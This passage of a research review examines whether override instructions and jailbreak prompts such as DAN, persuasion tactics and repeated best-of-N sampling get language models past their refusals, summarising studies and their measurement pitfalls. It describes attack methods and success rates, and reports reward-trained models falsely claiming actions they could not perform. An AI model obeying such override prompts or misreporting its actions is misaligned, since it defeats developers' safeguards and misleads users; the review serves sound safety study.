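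Models also drifted without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Messages that asked a model insistently about its own training and inner workings were among those that moved it furthest. Override instructions concern the same subject, so they may well have a similar effect, although the jailbreaks in this study assigned the model characters instead.

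However, when the researchers steered the models away from the Assistant end, the models took on other characters rather than drifting towards the base model. They took human names, invented birthplaces or, at the extreme, wrote mystical prose. The base version of Gemma had nearly the same persona dimensions as the finished model, and steering base models towards the Assistant end brought out helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. The base model could therefore already produce the characters at both ends of the axis, which fits the persona theory.

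The drift is also easy to reverse. A model's position depended mainly on the latest user message, which explained 53–77% of the variation, and much less on its previous position. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered several unethical requests. After some ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. A few normal questions may therefore undo the effect of an override instruction, even if the user thinks it still applies.

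Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona, the Assistant. A model's distance from that persona correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39–0.52), because the character it adopts also matters. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. None of the three models tested was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning, so post-training may hold leading products closer to their default persona.

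### What changing the weights does

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three ways of removing refusals by changing the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: fine-tuning on harmful examples, reinforcement learning that rewards harmful compliance, and removal of the refusal direction. All three brought harmful compliance close to the maximum score, but the resulting models were very different. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems and TruthfulQA, and how often the model invented an answer when asked about something that doesn't exist, all in percent.

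| Model and measure | Original assistant | Harmful examples | Harmful rewards | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 83.8 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| Llama, mathematics | 76.9 | 2.4 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 62.9 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 60.2 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 55.0 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen, invented answers | 60.8 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama, invented answers | 16.0 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 12.5 |

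The models trained on harmful rewards kept nearly all their mathematical ability and still rated harmful requests as policy violations about as strongly as the original assistants did. But they had learned to go along with every request, and they claimed to have done things they had no means of doing. A short round of further training reduced the rate of invented answers to 78.8% for Qwen and 2.0% for Llama, while harmful compliance stayed high. Refusing harmful requests and recognizing its own limits are evidently separate abilities in a model, though it can lose both at once.

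Kabir and Tiganj also report that an instruction to reflect on safety restored much more caution in the reward-trained models than in those trained on harmful examples. Their figures support this for Qwen, where the instruction lowered harmfulness on a five-point scale from 5.0 to 1.0 in the reward-trained model but only from 4.8 to 4.1 in the other. For Llama, the drops were about equal (from 5.0 to 2.7 and from 4.9 to 2.5). The study covers two small models with one training run each, and the fine-tuning on harmful examples may have done more damage partly because it took longer to reach the same compliance.

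None of the three methods restored the model to its state before safety training, even with full access to the weights. A prompt can't cause lasting damage of this kind, but it can reduce accuracy while it is in use.

### Can a model suppress its own training on request?

An override instruction seems to require the model to find the influence of its training internally and suppress it. The closest experiments tell models to suppress a concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The word's representation was weaker when the models were told not to think about it, but in most models it was still stronger than that of words the prompt hadn't mentioned. Lindsey calls the mechanisms "highly imperfect".

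Other studies disagree about how complete the suppression is. Baldelli and colleagues (discussed below) cite work by Kowalski and colleagues in which the instruction made a concept as hard to detect as one the prompt had never mentioned. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a suppressed concept was harder to detect than one the prompt simply mentioned, but far easier to detect than an absent one. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that a forbidden concept became more accessible immediately after the instruction not to mention it.

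Stricter experiments borrow from neurofeedback, in which people learn to control a signal from their own brains. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gave models example sentences with labels computed from their activations, and found that they could produce the activations for a requested label. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that a model could do this just by writing a similar sentence. They made four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score based on their activations, and found small and inconsistent effects.

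In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested models both when they could choose their sentences and when the sentence was fixed. One model moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale when it could choose its sentences, but a different model of similar skill could move that score about as far by writing the sentences for it. When the sentence was fixed, seven of ten models showed no control and the other three moved their scores by at most 2 points.

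Suppressing a trained tendency is probably harder than any of this. The model has a representation of the concept "aquariums", whereas the effect of human feedback is spread across the weights and involved in nearly everything the assistant writes. These experiments didn't test whether a model can identify that effect, and they give little reason to expect that it can. When an override instruction changes the answer, it is more likely to have worked as any other text in the prompt might than by causing the model to identify and reduce the effect of its training.

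## Controlled tests of whether override instructions end refusals

### From bare instructions to DAN

Within days of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, people were telling it to ignore its safety rules and posting the results. On 5 December, one user tried to reproduce the jailbreaks then circulating, using a question about hotwiring a car. The user could not get the instruction to ignore its content filter to work by itself. In one attempt, the chatbot answered only after three prompts with reminders, and the user credited the reminders. In another, it replied that it couldn't ignore its programming. Telling it to switch to an unsafe mode had worked the day before but no longer did, although a longer prompt based on the same idea still worked. One person made these few attempts, apparently while OpenAI was changing the product, but they are among the few tests of a bare override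 instruction.

Users moved on to longer prompts. The best known is DAN (short for "do anything now"), which tells ChatGPT to play a character that doesn't have to follow its rules. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) classifies DAN as a combination of two techniques, an instruction and an invented situation that makes the instruction seem authoritative.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites over a year. They sorted the prompts into families with similar wording and took five from each of the 11 largest families, one of which contained the original DAN and its close variants. They tested these 55 prompts on six models, using 390 questions in 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted and asking each question five times per prompt. They also asked the questions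 without any jailbreak.

On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 15 of the 55 prompts worked more than 95% of the time. The researchers repeated the test on two later versions. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 |
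| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 |

By November, the model was much less likely to answer with a typical jailbreak prompt than without one. It even refused to do simple arithmetic inside many of these prompts. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard, which could have been an external filter or further training. Claude v1.3 similarly refused harmless requests inside role-play prompts. The safeguard's effect depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Rewording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and a prompt from one of the smaller families still worked 86.7% of the time without rewording.

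Little evidence exists on how DAN prompts perform on recent models. Failure First's *What happens when you test a 2022 DAN prompt* describes a small pilot with 64 jailbreak attempts, 17 of them DAN-type. GPT-5.2 Codex complied with none of the 64, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with almost none, although a filter blocked 18 of the attempts before they reached Claude. Two much smaller models each received five DAN prompts. Llama 3.2 refused all five, while a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with three.

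These samples are too small to give precise rates. A prompt that works 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing 17 independent attempts in a row. Both larger models have since had successors. DAN prompts also still worked in some settings. In the jailbreak conversations that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed, they succeeded 31.8% of the time, excluding one unusually easy task.

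In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak well enough to produce a useful answer. A low success rate can therefore reflect a model's lack of ability as well as good safety training.

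### One prompt on 23 models

Most comparisons between models also vary the jailbreak, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the model. In a 2026 test, a researcher ran the same jailbreak, an unpublished template with a slot for any request, on 23 models from seven companies. Each model received 179 forbidden requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, both plainly and inside the template. Where possible, the researcher tested each model with step-by-step reasoning and again with reasoning off or as low as the provider allowed. A judge model scored how specific and convincing each answer was, and only a perfect score counted as a success.

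The template worked on about 100% of requests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and all the DeepSeek models, but never with Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. Of the 21 models tested, 17 gave at least one fully successful answer without reasoning, and 15 did with reasoning.

Reasoning made some models much harder to jailbreak. The prompt's success rate on Kimi K2.5 was 99.4% without reasoning and 23.5% with it. On its successor, Kimi K3, reasoning lowered the rate from about 20% to zero, and in at least 86% of cases K3's written reasoning identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. But reasoning did not protect Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the extra thinking seemed to make its harmful answers more detailed. Reasoning probably helps when training has taught the model to use it to examine the request. Otherwise, it may just make the model better at carrying out a request it has accepted.

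The zeros don't all have the same explanation. About half of the requests to the newer Opus and Sonnet models returned empty responses, which suggests an external filter blocked them. Haiku 4.5 returned no empty responses, so its zero is better evidence that the model itself resisted, though a filter can also return a short written refusal. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, 64% of requests were blocked with reasoning off, and all were blocked with it on. Results like these measure how well the whole product resists a prompt, so they can't show what the model would have done without the filter.

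Each figure also comes from a single run. If the true success rate were 1.7%, 179 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty. Even with a low success rate, a user who keeps trying can eventually succeed.

The researcher then removed one of the template's six parts at a time, with reasoning off and without retesting the newest models. One part mattered on nearly every model, though by very different amounts. Removing it cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to almost zero, but by 49 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still answered 47% of requests. Another part was unnecessary, although the researcher had expected it to matter. Each of the other four was important for at least one model, but which ones mattered varied by model.

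### What the prompt adds

A jailbreak prompt's effect is the share of forbidden requests a model answers with the prompt minus the share it answers without it. The attack success rate is only the first of these, so it overstates the effect when a model would answer some of the requests anyway. In the 23-model test, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests when asked plainly, usually describing the information as public knowledge. It answered none when the requests were placed in the jailbreak template, so the template lowered its rate by 8.4 percentage points.

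After this subtraction, the average prompt in Shen and colleagues' study added 27.5 points to the success rate on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but only 2.7 points on Google's PaLM 2. PaLM 2 answered an average of 55.5% of the questions with a jailbreak and 52.8% without one. Dolly, an open model without human-feedback training, refused few questions even without a jailbreak, and the prompts raised its rate only from 85.7% to 87.0%.

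A model that already answers most questions leaves little room for improvement, so it can also help to look at the share of refusals that a prompt removes. If the prompt never causes a new refusal, this share is

(s − b) / (1 − b).

If a prompt causes no new refusals, the share of refusals it ends is the increase in the answer rate divided by the original refusal rate. For GPT-3.5, that is 0.275 / 0.59, or about 47%. But prompts often do cause new refusals. The average prompt raised GPT-3.5's answer rate from 5.3% to 51.7% for questions about illegal activity, but lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6% for political lobbying. Shen and colleagues read the answers and found that some prompts had given the model a character who wouldn't do the task. One such character existed only to satisfy men's desires and declined to write campaign emails. The overall average combines refusals that the prompt ended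 with refusals that it caused. A better test would compare the answers to each question with and without the prompt and count the changes in each direction.

### Persuasion without an override

A plain request is still an imperfect control, since adding any text to it may change the answer. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each prompt that used a principle of persuasion with one that did not use it but was similar in length, tone and context. They tested seven principles from social psychology, including authority, commitment (the wish to stay consistent with one's earlier behaviour) and unity (a sense of shared identity).

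Researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, how to make six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect was positive in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and statistically significant in 19.

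Ordinary social pressure can end some refusals without any mention of the model's training. If an override prompt also claims authority or flatters the model, the claim or the flattery could explain part of its success.

The choice of control prompt affected compliance as much as the persuasion did. Averaged over the same models and substances, compliance with the controls ranged from 19% to 57%, depending on which principle they were paired with. That 38-point spread among prompts meant to be neutral is larger than the effect of the most effective principle, commitment, which raised compliance by 36 points (from 47% to 83%). Authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%, but would have appeared to lower it by 22 points if compared with the social proof control, which had a rate of 57%.

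The absolute rates also may not apply to other requests, because the researchers deliberately chose substances on which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the same prompts might do much less for a request that a model always refuses.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, an earlier study with 28,000 conversations, the team raised compliance on GPT-4o mini from 33% to 72%. They attribute the smaller effect in the newer experiment to larger reasoning models and a harder request than the earlier one, which was to insult the user. Since both the models and the request changed, the two studies can't show how much of the difference was due to better resistance.

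Persuasion has also had some success on later models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a single persuasive message, with no second attempt, worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. These are raw success rates, so they aren't comparable with the 16-point gain in the Wharton experiment. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was also the least robust across the two kinds of attack that all three faced, so resistance doesn't necessarily improve with every release.

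Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested a related technique that the Wharton team had not. The user first makes a large request, which the model is expected to refuse, and then a smaller one. Jordan tested nine models with 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of real institution, repeating each request ten times. Another condition replaced the large request with a harmless factual question. The table gives compliance rates for four of the models, in percent.

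| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The technique more than doubled compliance on Opus 5 but reduced it on the other three models. Asking a harmless question first reduced compliance on all nine. If Jordan had used that condition as the only control, the technique would have appeared to raise Haiku 4.5's compliance by 13.5 points, when it actually lowered compliance by 16 points relative to simply asking. An experiment on override instructions could mislead in the same way if it compared them only with another opening message.

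The gains also didn't extend to other refusals. Jordan tested six of the models on requests from public benchmarks that they sometimes refused. None became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Changing what the user asked for was much more effective. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests to explain the same topic, 263 of them always received an answer. Someone who adds an override instruction and also changes the request could easily credit the instruction for the effect of the changed request.

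### Training models to rank instructions

Developers try to limit what a user can override by teaching models to rank instructions. Wallace and colleagues (2024), cited in *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026), studied how models prioritise system prompts, user messages and tool outputs. The basic method is to train the model on conversations in which a lower-ranked message contradicts a higher-ranked one, and to reward it for following the higher-ranked one. When the instructions are compatible, it should follow both. What the model learns may not carry over to conflicts unlike those it was trained on.

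Geng and colleagues tested the ranking with pairs of harmless, conflicting instructions, chosen so that a program could check which one the model followed. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences and the user fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict and tested each instruction in both positions, for a total of 1,200 cases. They then repeated the test with longer and more natural wording. The six models came from the Qwen, Llama, Claude and GPT families and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

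When given a single instruction, the models followed it 75–91% of the time. When two instructions conflicted, they followed the one in the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average, depending on the model. Adding to the system prompt that the model must always follow its instruction usually helped, but the best result was only 63.8%, for GPT-4o on the simpler wording. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones in the same family, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on average than GPT-4o mini.

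Not all the remaining cases were victories for the user. Some answers satisfied neither instruction, for instance by mixing two languages when each side had demanded a different one. Geng and colleagues therefore also calculated

R₁ / (R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ is the share of answers that followed only the system prompt's instruction and R₂ the share that followed only the user's. This shows which side the model chose when it clearly chose one. The models also had preferences about the instructions themselves, whichever side gave them, and rarely pointed out the conflict.

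In these tests the user never told the model to ignore the system prompt, but asking for something different was often enough to override it. So if an override instruction seems to defeat an operator's rule about length or format, an ordinary request may have worked too. Geng and colleagues also found that claims of authority, expertise or consensus influenced the models more than the official roles did, which agrees with the Wharton results.

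These percentages don't apply to safety refusals, because overruling the operator is different from overcoming safety training. In a conflict over the number of sentences, neither instruction is harmful, and a chatbot will refuse many dangerous requests even without a system prompt because the tendency to refuse is in its weights. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are little evidence of how well current models follow the ranking. The role of a message can still matter for refusals. For example, a role-play prompt from Wei and colleagues worked on GPT-4 only as a system prompt.

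### The missing test

None of the larger experiments above reports results for a request that adds only an instruction to ignore the model's training. The prompts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens. One of their largest families of prompts combined an override instruction with several other tactics, and those prompts averaged 934 tokens.

The 23-model test also doesn't show what each part of its prompt does alone, because it removed parts one at a time and so measured only what each adds to the others. If a jailbreak needs two parts together, removing either one reduces success to zero, even though neither has any effect alone. Removing a part can also change nothing even though it would work alone, because another part is enough by itself. Measuring what a part does alone requires a separate test. Six parts allow 64 combinations, and the complete prompt and the six versions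 with one part missing cover only seven of them.

*Guarding the Guardrails* comes somewhat closer to a controlled test by distinguishing techniques used alone from those used in combination. Most of the conversations combined several techniques, and role play appeared in a combination 331 times. The techniques most often used alone were harmless-sounding context, tricks with wording and gradual steering of the conversation. Used alone, tricks with wording succeeded in 12 of 41 cases (29%) and gradual steering in 12 of 36 (33%), about the same as the composite DAN prompts. The comparison was not controlled, however, because the attempts differed in more than the technique. The paper also doesn't give a success rate for an override instruction on its own.

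The indirect evidence suggests that override instructions have little effect on recent, well-trained models. They were already failing in December 2022, and developers have had years to train against them. DAN prompts, which also tell the model to play a character, had almost no effect on the two larger models in Failure First's pilot. For models with weaker safety training, such as the small DeepSeek-R1, any estimate would be a guess.

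A direct test would not be difficult. It would give the same model plain requests, requests with neutral control text, requests with the override instruction alone, and requests with a complete jailbreak. The test would need more requests than most of these studies used, because the effect may be small. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% between two separate sets of requests would require about 430 requests in each set. Using the same requests in every condition could reduce that number, depending on how consistently the model answers them.

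## Repeated runs of the same prompt

A prompt that worked once may not work again, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. A success rate averaged over many requests doesn't show whether a particular prompt will work repeatedly.

### Sampling and temperature

At each step, the model gives every possible next token i a score, z_i. The software running the model turns these scores into probabilities with

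P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature 0, the software simply takes the top token every time.

Suppose that at a temperature (T) of 1, the first token begins a refusal 98% of the time and an answer 2% of the time, so the odds favor refusal 49 to 1. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the odds, to 2,401 to 1. Raising T to 2 takes the square root of the original odds, giving 7 to 1, so the model begins an answer one time in eight. Developers can often set the temperature, but chatbot users usually can't.

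In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random draws). A judge model classified each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The table gives the percentage of requests whose answers fell into more than one category.

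| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

Many of these changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests whose outcome changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied by far the most, perhaps because it is unclear whether such requests are harmful, while responses about self-harm hardly varied.

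Some of the instability came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests at temperature 0, where rounding differences in the hardware can still change an answer. For nine of those requests, the judge gave the identical answers different labels. All four models are also fairly small, and larger ones may be more stable.

Results can also vary between runs of the same jailbreak prompt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) sampled ten answers to each of its jailbreak prompts. Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five got both the lowest and highest possible scores. Some variation of this kind probably comes from inconsistency in the model that judges the answers. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge model gave ten harmful verdicts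 in a row, and success rates were 12–24 points lower than with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0.

### Many tries

If a prompt works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.02, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. That may be good enough for an attacker who needs one usable answer and can recognise it.

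A prompt that works only some of the time is no use to someone who needs a dependable answer. If it works with probability p on each run, the chance that it works on all of n independent runs is pⁿ, so a prompt that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of working ten times in a row. Generating many answers and choosing among them doesn't help if the user doesn't know the right one, because the user would probably pick whichever sounded most candid, and a candid tone is poor evidence that an answer is true.

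Repetition can also make a useless override instruction look effective, because the plain request might have worked after enough attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no jailbreak. None succeeded when they took one answer per request. When they took 100 answers per request, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100% by a search for refusal phrases, 50% by a judge model, and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. The phrase search counted incoherent text as a success if it contained no refusal. Thirty attempts with an override instruction should therefore be compared with thirty attempts without it.

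In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the text, and stopped when one version worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually gave harmful answers to 78% of the requests, and GPT-4o to 89%. Asking Claude once, with no changes, had worked for 0.6%. But prompts that had succeeded worked again only about 20% of the time when rerun.

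The success rate grew smoothly with the number of tries N, roughly following

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

with a and b fitted for each model. Using only the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues could predict the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

If a request has a fixed chance p of succeeding on each try, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. The average over many requests can fall much more slowly, because p varies between requests and those with the lowest p keep failing. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and proves that, for large N, the share of requests that still fail shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many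 requests have a p close to zero. With α = 0.5, for example, cutting that share to a tenth takes 100 times as many tries.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the fixed exponent. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent drifted as N grew, which fits a distribution with fewer extremely resistant requests. The shape of the curve is hard to determine from the 2024 data, partly because the tries were not fully independent. They came in batches and stopped at the first success, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out.

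For newer models, most available results are for attacks that search for a better prompt instead of repeating the same one. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), individual attempts rarely succeeded, but an automated search found at least one that worked in most scenarios about cyberattacks, influence operations and other general harms. It did so in fewer than half of the scenarios about biology and chemistry.

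Searching longer for a successful attack brings diminishing returns. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, 247 of the 477 successes of one iterative attack on Fable 5 came at its first step, and new successes had dropped sharply by the third. This would be expected if the attack succeeds much more easily on some requests than on others.

### One average, two situations

A success rate of 2% could mean that every request works 2% of the time, or that 2% of requests always work and the rest never do.

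| | Every request works 2% of the time | 2% of requests always work |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate on one try | 2% | 2% |
| Requests with at least one success in 100 tries | 87% | 2% |
| Chance that a success can be repeated | 2% | 100% |

In the first situation, an attacker who keeps retrying can get the model to comply with nearly every request, and nobody gets a dependable answer. In the second, retrying doesn't help, but the model always complies with a few requests. Testing each request once can't distinguish the two situations.

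Real models seem to fall in between. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took 65 requests that GPT-4o refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 refused, and reworded each of them 25 times. GPT-4o gave at least some of the forbidden content for 4.4% of the rewordings, and GPT-4.1 for 5.3%. If every request had carried the same risk and the rewordings were independent, about 67% of the requests to GPT-4o and 74% of those to GPT-4.1 would have succeeded at least once, but only 28% and 32% did. The risk depended heavily on what the user wanted. Requests for malware code never succeeded, while rewordings of requests for ransomware text succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1.

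### Why published rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success rates with the same name often measure different things. In one paper they examined, a new attack on Llama 2 13B Chat had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an older one. The new attack generated 392 answers per request and kept the most promising, while the older one generated a single final answer. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

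They also repeated plain requests 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A large comparison of jailbreaks had reported an 88% success rate for its best method on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that method's apparent success could have come from repetition.

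Changing the number and arrangement of tries can reverse the ranking of two jailbreak methods. On the small model Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues first found that one method beat another by 64% to 32%, but it lost by 16% to 66% under a different allowance of tries.

Errors by the judge distort the rates further. If the true success rate is a, and the judge accepts a share t of the real successes and a share f of the failures, the expected measured rate is

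t × a + f × (1 − a).

With t = 0.9, f = 0.05 and a true rate of 2%, the measured rate is 6.7%, and most of the apparent successes are mistakes. This is a serious problem for override instructions if their true effect is small. The errors may also vary with the model or the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages that are rare in training data, the success rate was 96.0% when measured by the search for refusal phrases but 2.7% when measured by the judge model. Many of Vicuna's answers only translated the request back into English.

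The requests themselves may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics in one dataset and found only one that clearly violated OpenAI's policy. This may explain why GPT-3.5 answered almost all of Shen and colleagues' questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety training.

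### Small changes in wording

Users who pass a prompt around often alter it slightly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 370 harmful requests on five models at temperature 0, using the original wording and four other versions with the same meaning. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other version.

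To check that this wasn't chance, they repeated the original wording five times on two of the models. No request went from safe to unsafe. Larsen found some flips at temperature 0, but used finer categories and a judge whose ratings could also vary randomly.

No version was the most dangerous for every model, and most of the statistically significant effects made the models safer. Rewording also made the models refuse 6–18% of the harmless requests in a separate set, although they had answered these in their original wording. An experiment on override instructions should therefore use several phrasings of both the instruction and the neutral control.

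The surrounding conversation can also affect whether a prompt works. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) varied the context while keeping the request and the jailbreak the same, and concluded that a success rate measured under default conditions can be an incomplete measure. The same override instruction might work differently for two users if only one has a long chat history.

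### Later turns and later models

A model that has answered one forbidden question may go on to answer others. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports this for follow-up questions, and in *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) a second request to refine a harmful answer succeeded more than 75% of the time on every model tested. Those requests stayed on the same subject, and the harmful answer was still in the conversation. Changing the subject may stop the model from answering, as it sometimes did in Lu and colleagues' conversation with Qwen.

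A successful second turn doesn't prove that the first had a lasting effect, either. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* also found cases in which a model refused the first question and then answered an unrelated forbidden one. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, but the jailbreaks it describes came in the first or second round. Conversations in which the first message succeeded ended after that round. None of these studies tested how long a bare override instruction lasts.

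Even a minimal change in training can stop a prompt from working. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 75 base models with a billion parameters the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. A jailbreak prompt that worked at least 90% of the time on one version did so on the other in 75.0% of cases. The figure was 60.9% between models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the same in 67% of pairs after repeated post-training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. Random variation in the answers accounts for some of these changes, but real updates usually alter the training data too, so prompts may well keep working less often after them.

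Evidence from commercial models is similar. Besides the drop Shen and colleagues saw on GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues found a decline across model releases that was particularly clear within a single model family. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested a new jailbreak method on frontier models in May 2026 and later on GPT-5.6 Sol, where it was much less effective. The four older methods in the follow-up either failed or triggered OpenAI's filters. The researchers had disclosed the new method between the two tests, which may partly explain the drop in its effectiveness.

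## Harmless tests of whether the earlier model comes back

A base model differs from the assistant made from it in many ways unrelated to forbidden requests. For example, its answers vary more, and its uncertainty usually predicts its mistakes better. If an override instruction removes the influence of human feedback, these traits should also return, and researchers can test for them without using harmful content.

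### Variety

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, had several models answer each of 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times, cut the answers off at 40 tokens, and grouped those with similar wording. With Qwen3 14B, the base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the assistant's into 3.58. Liu also tested two model families that have a public checkpoint for each training stage, and their answers lost much less variety.

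| Model | Average groups out of ten | Questions with a single group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 9.26 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, assistant | 3.58 | 28.5 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 9.28 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 8.63 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B after DPO as well (Zephyr) | 8.01 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.46 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning (Tulu 3) | 9.02 | 0.0 |
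| Finished Tulu 3 8B | 9.31 | 0.5 |

Testing an override instruction on Tulu 3 8B with these questions would be pointless, because the model has lost almost no variety. Qwen is a better candidate, but the size of its gap depends on answer length. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens increased the assistant's average from 3.02 groups to 8.30 and cut the share of questions with a single group from 32% to 8%. Part of this change is an artefact, because long answers that say the same thing in different words can be put in separate groups. When Liu grouped the answers to all 790 questions by meaning instead, the share with a single group rose from 40% to 79%.

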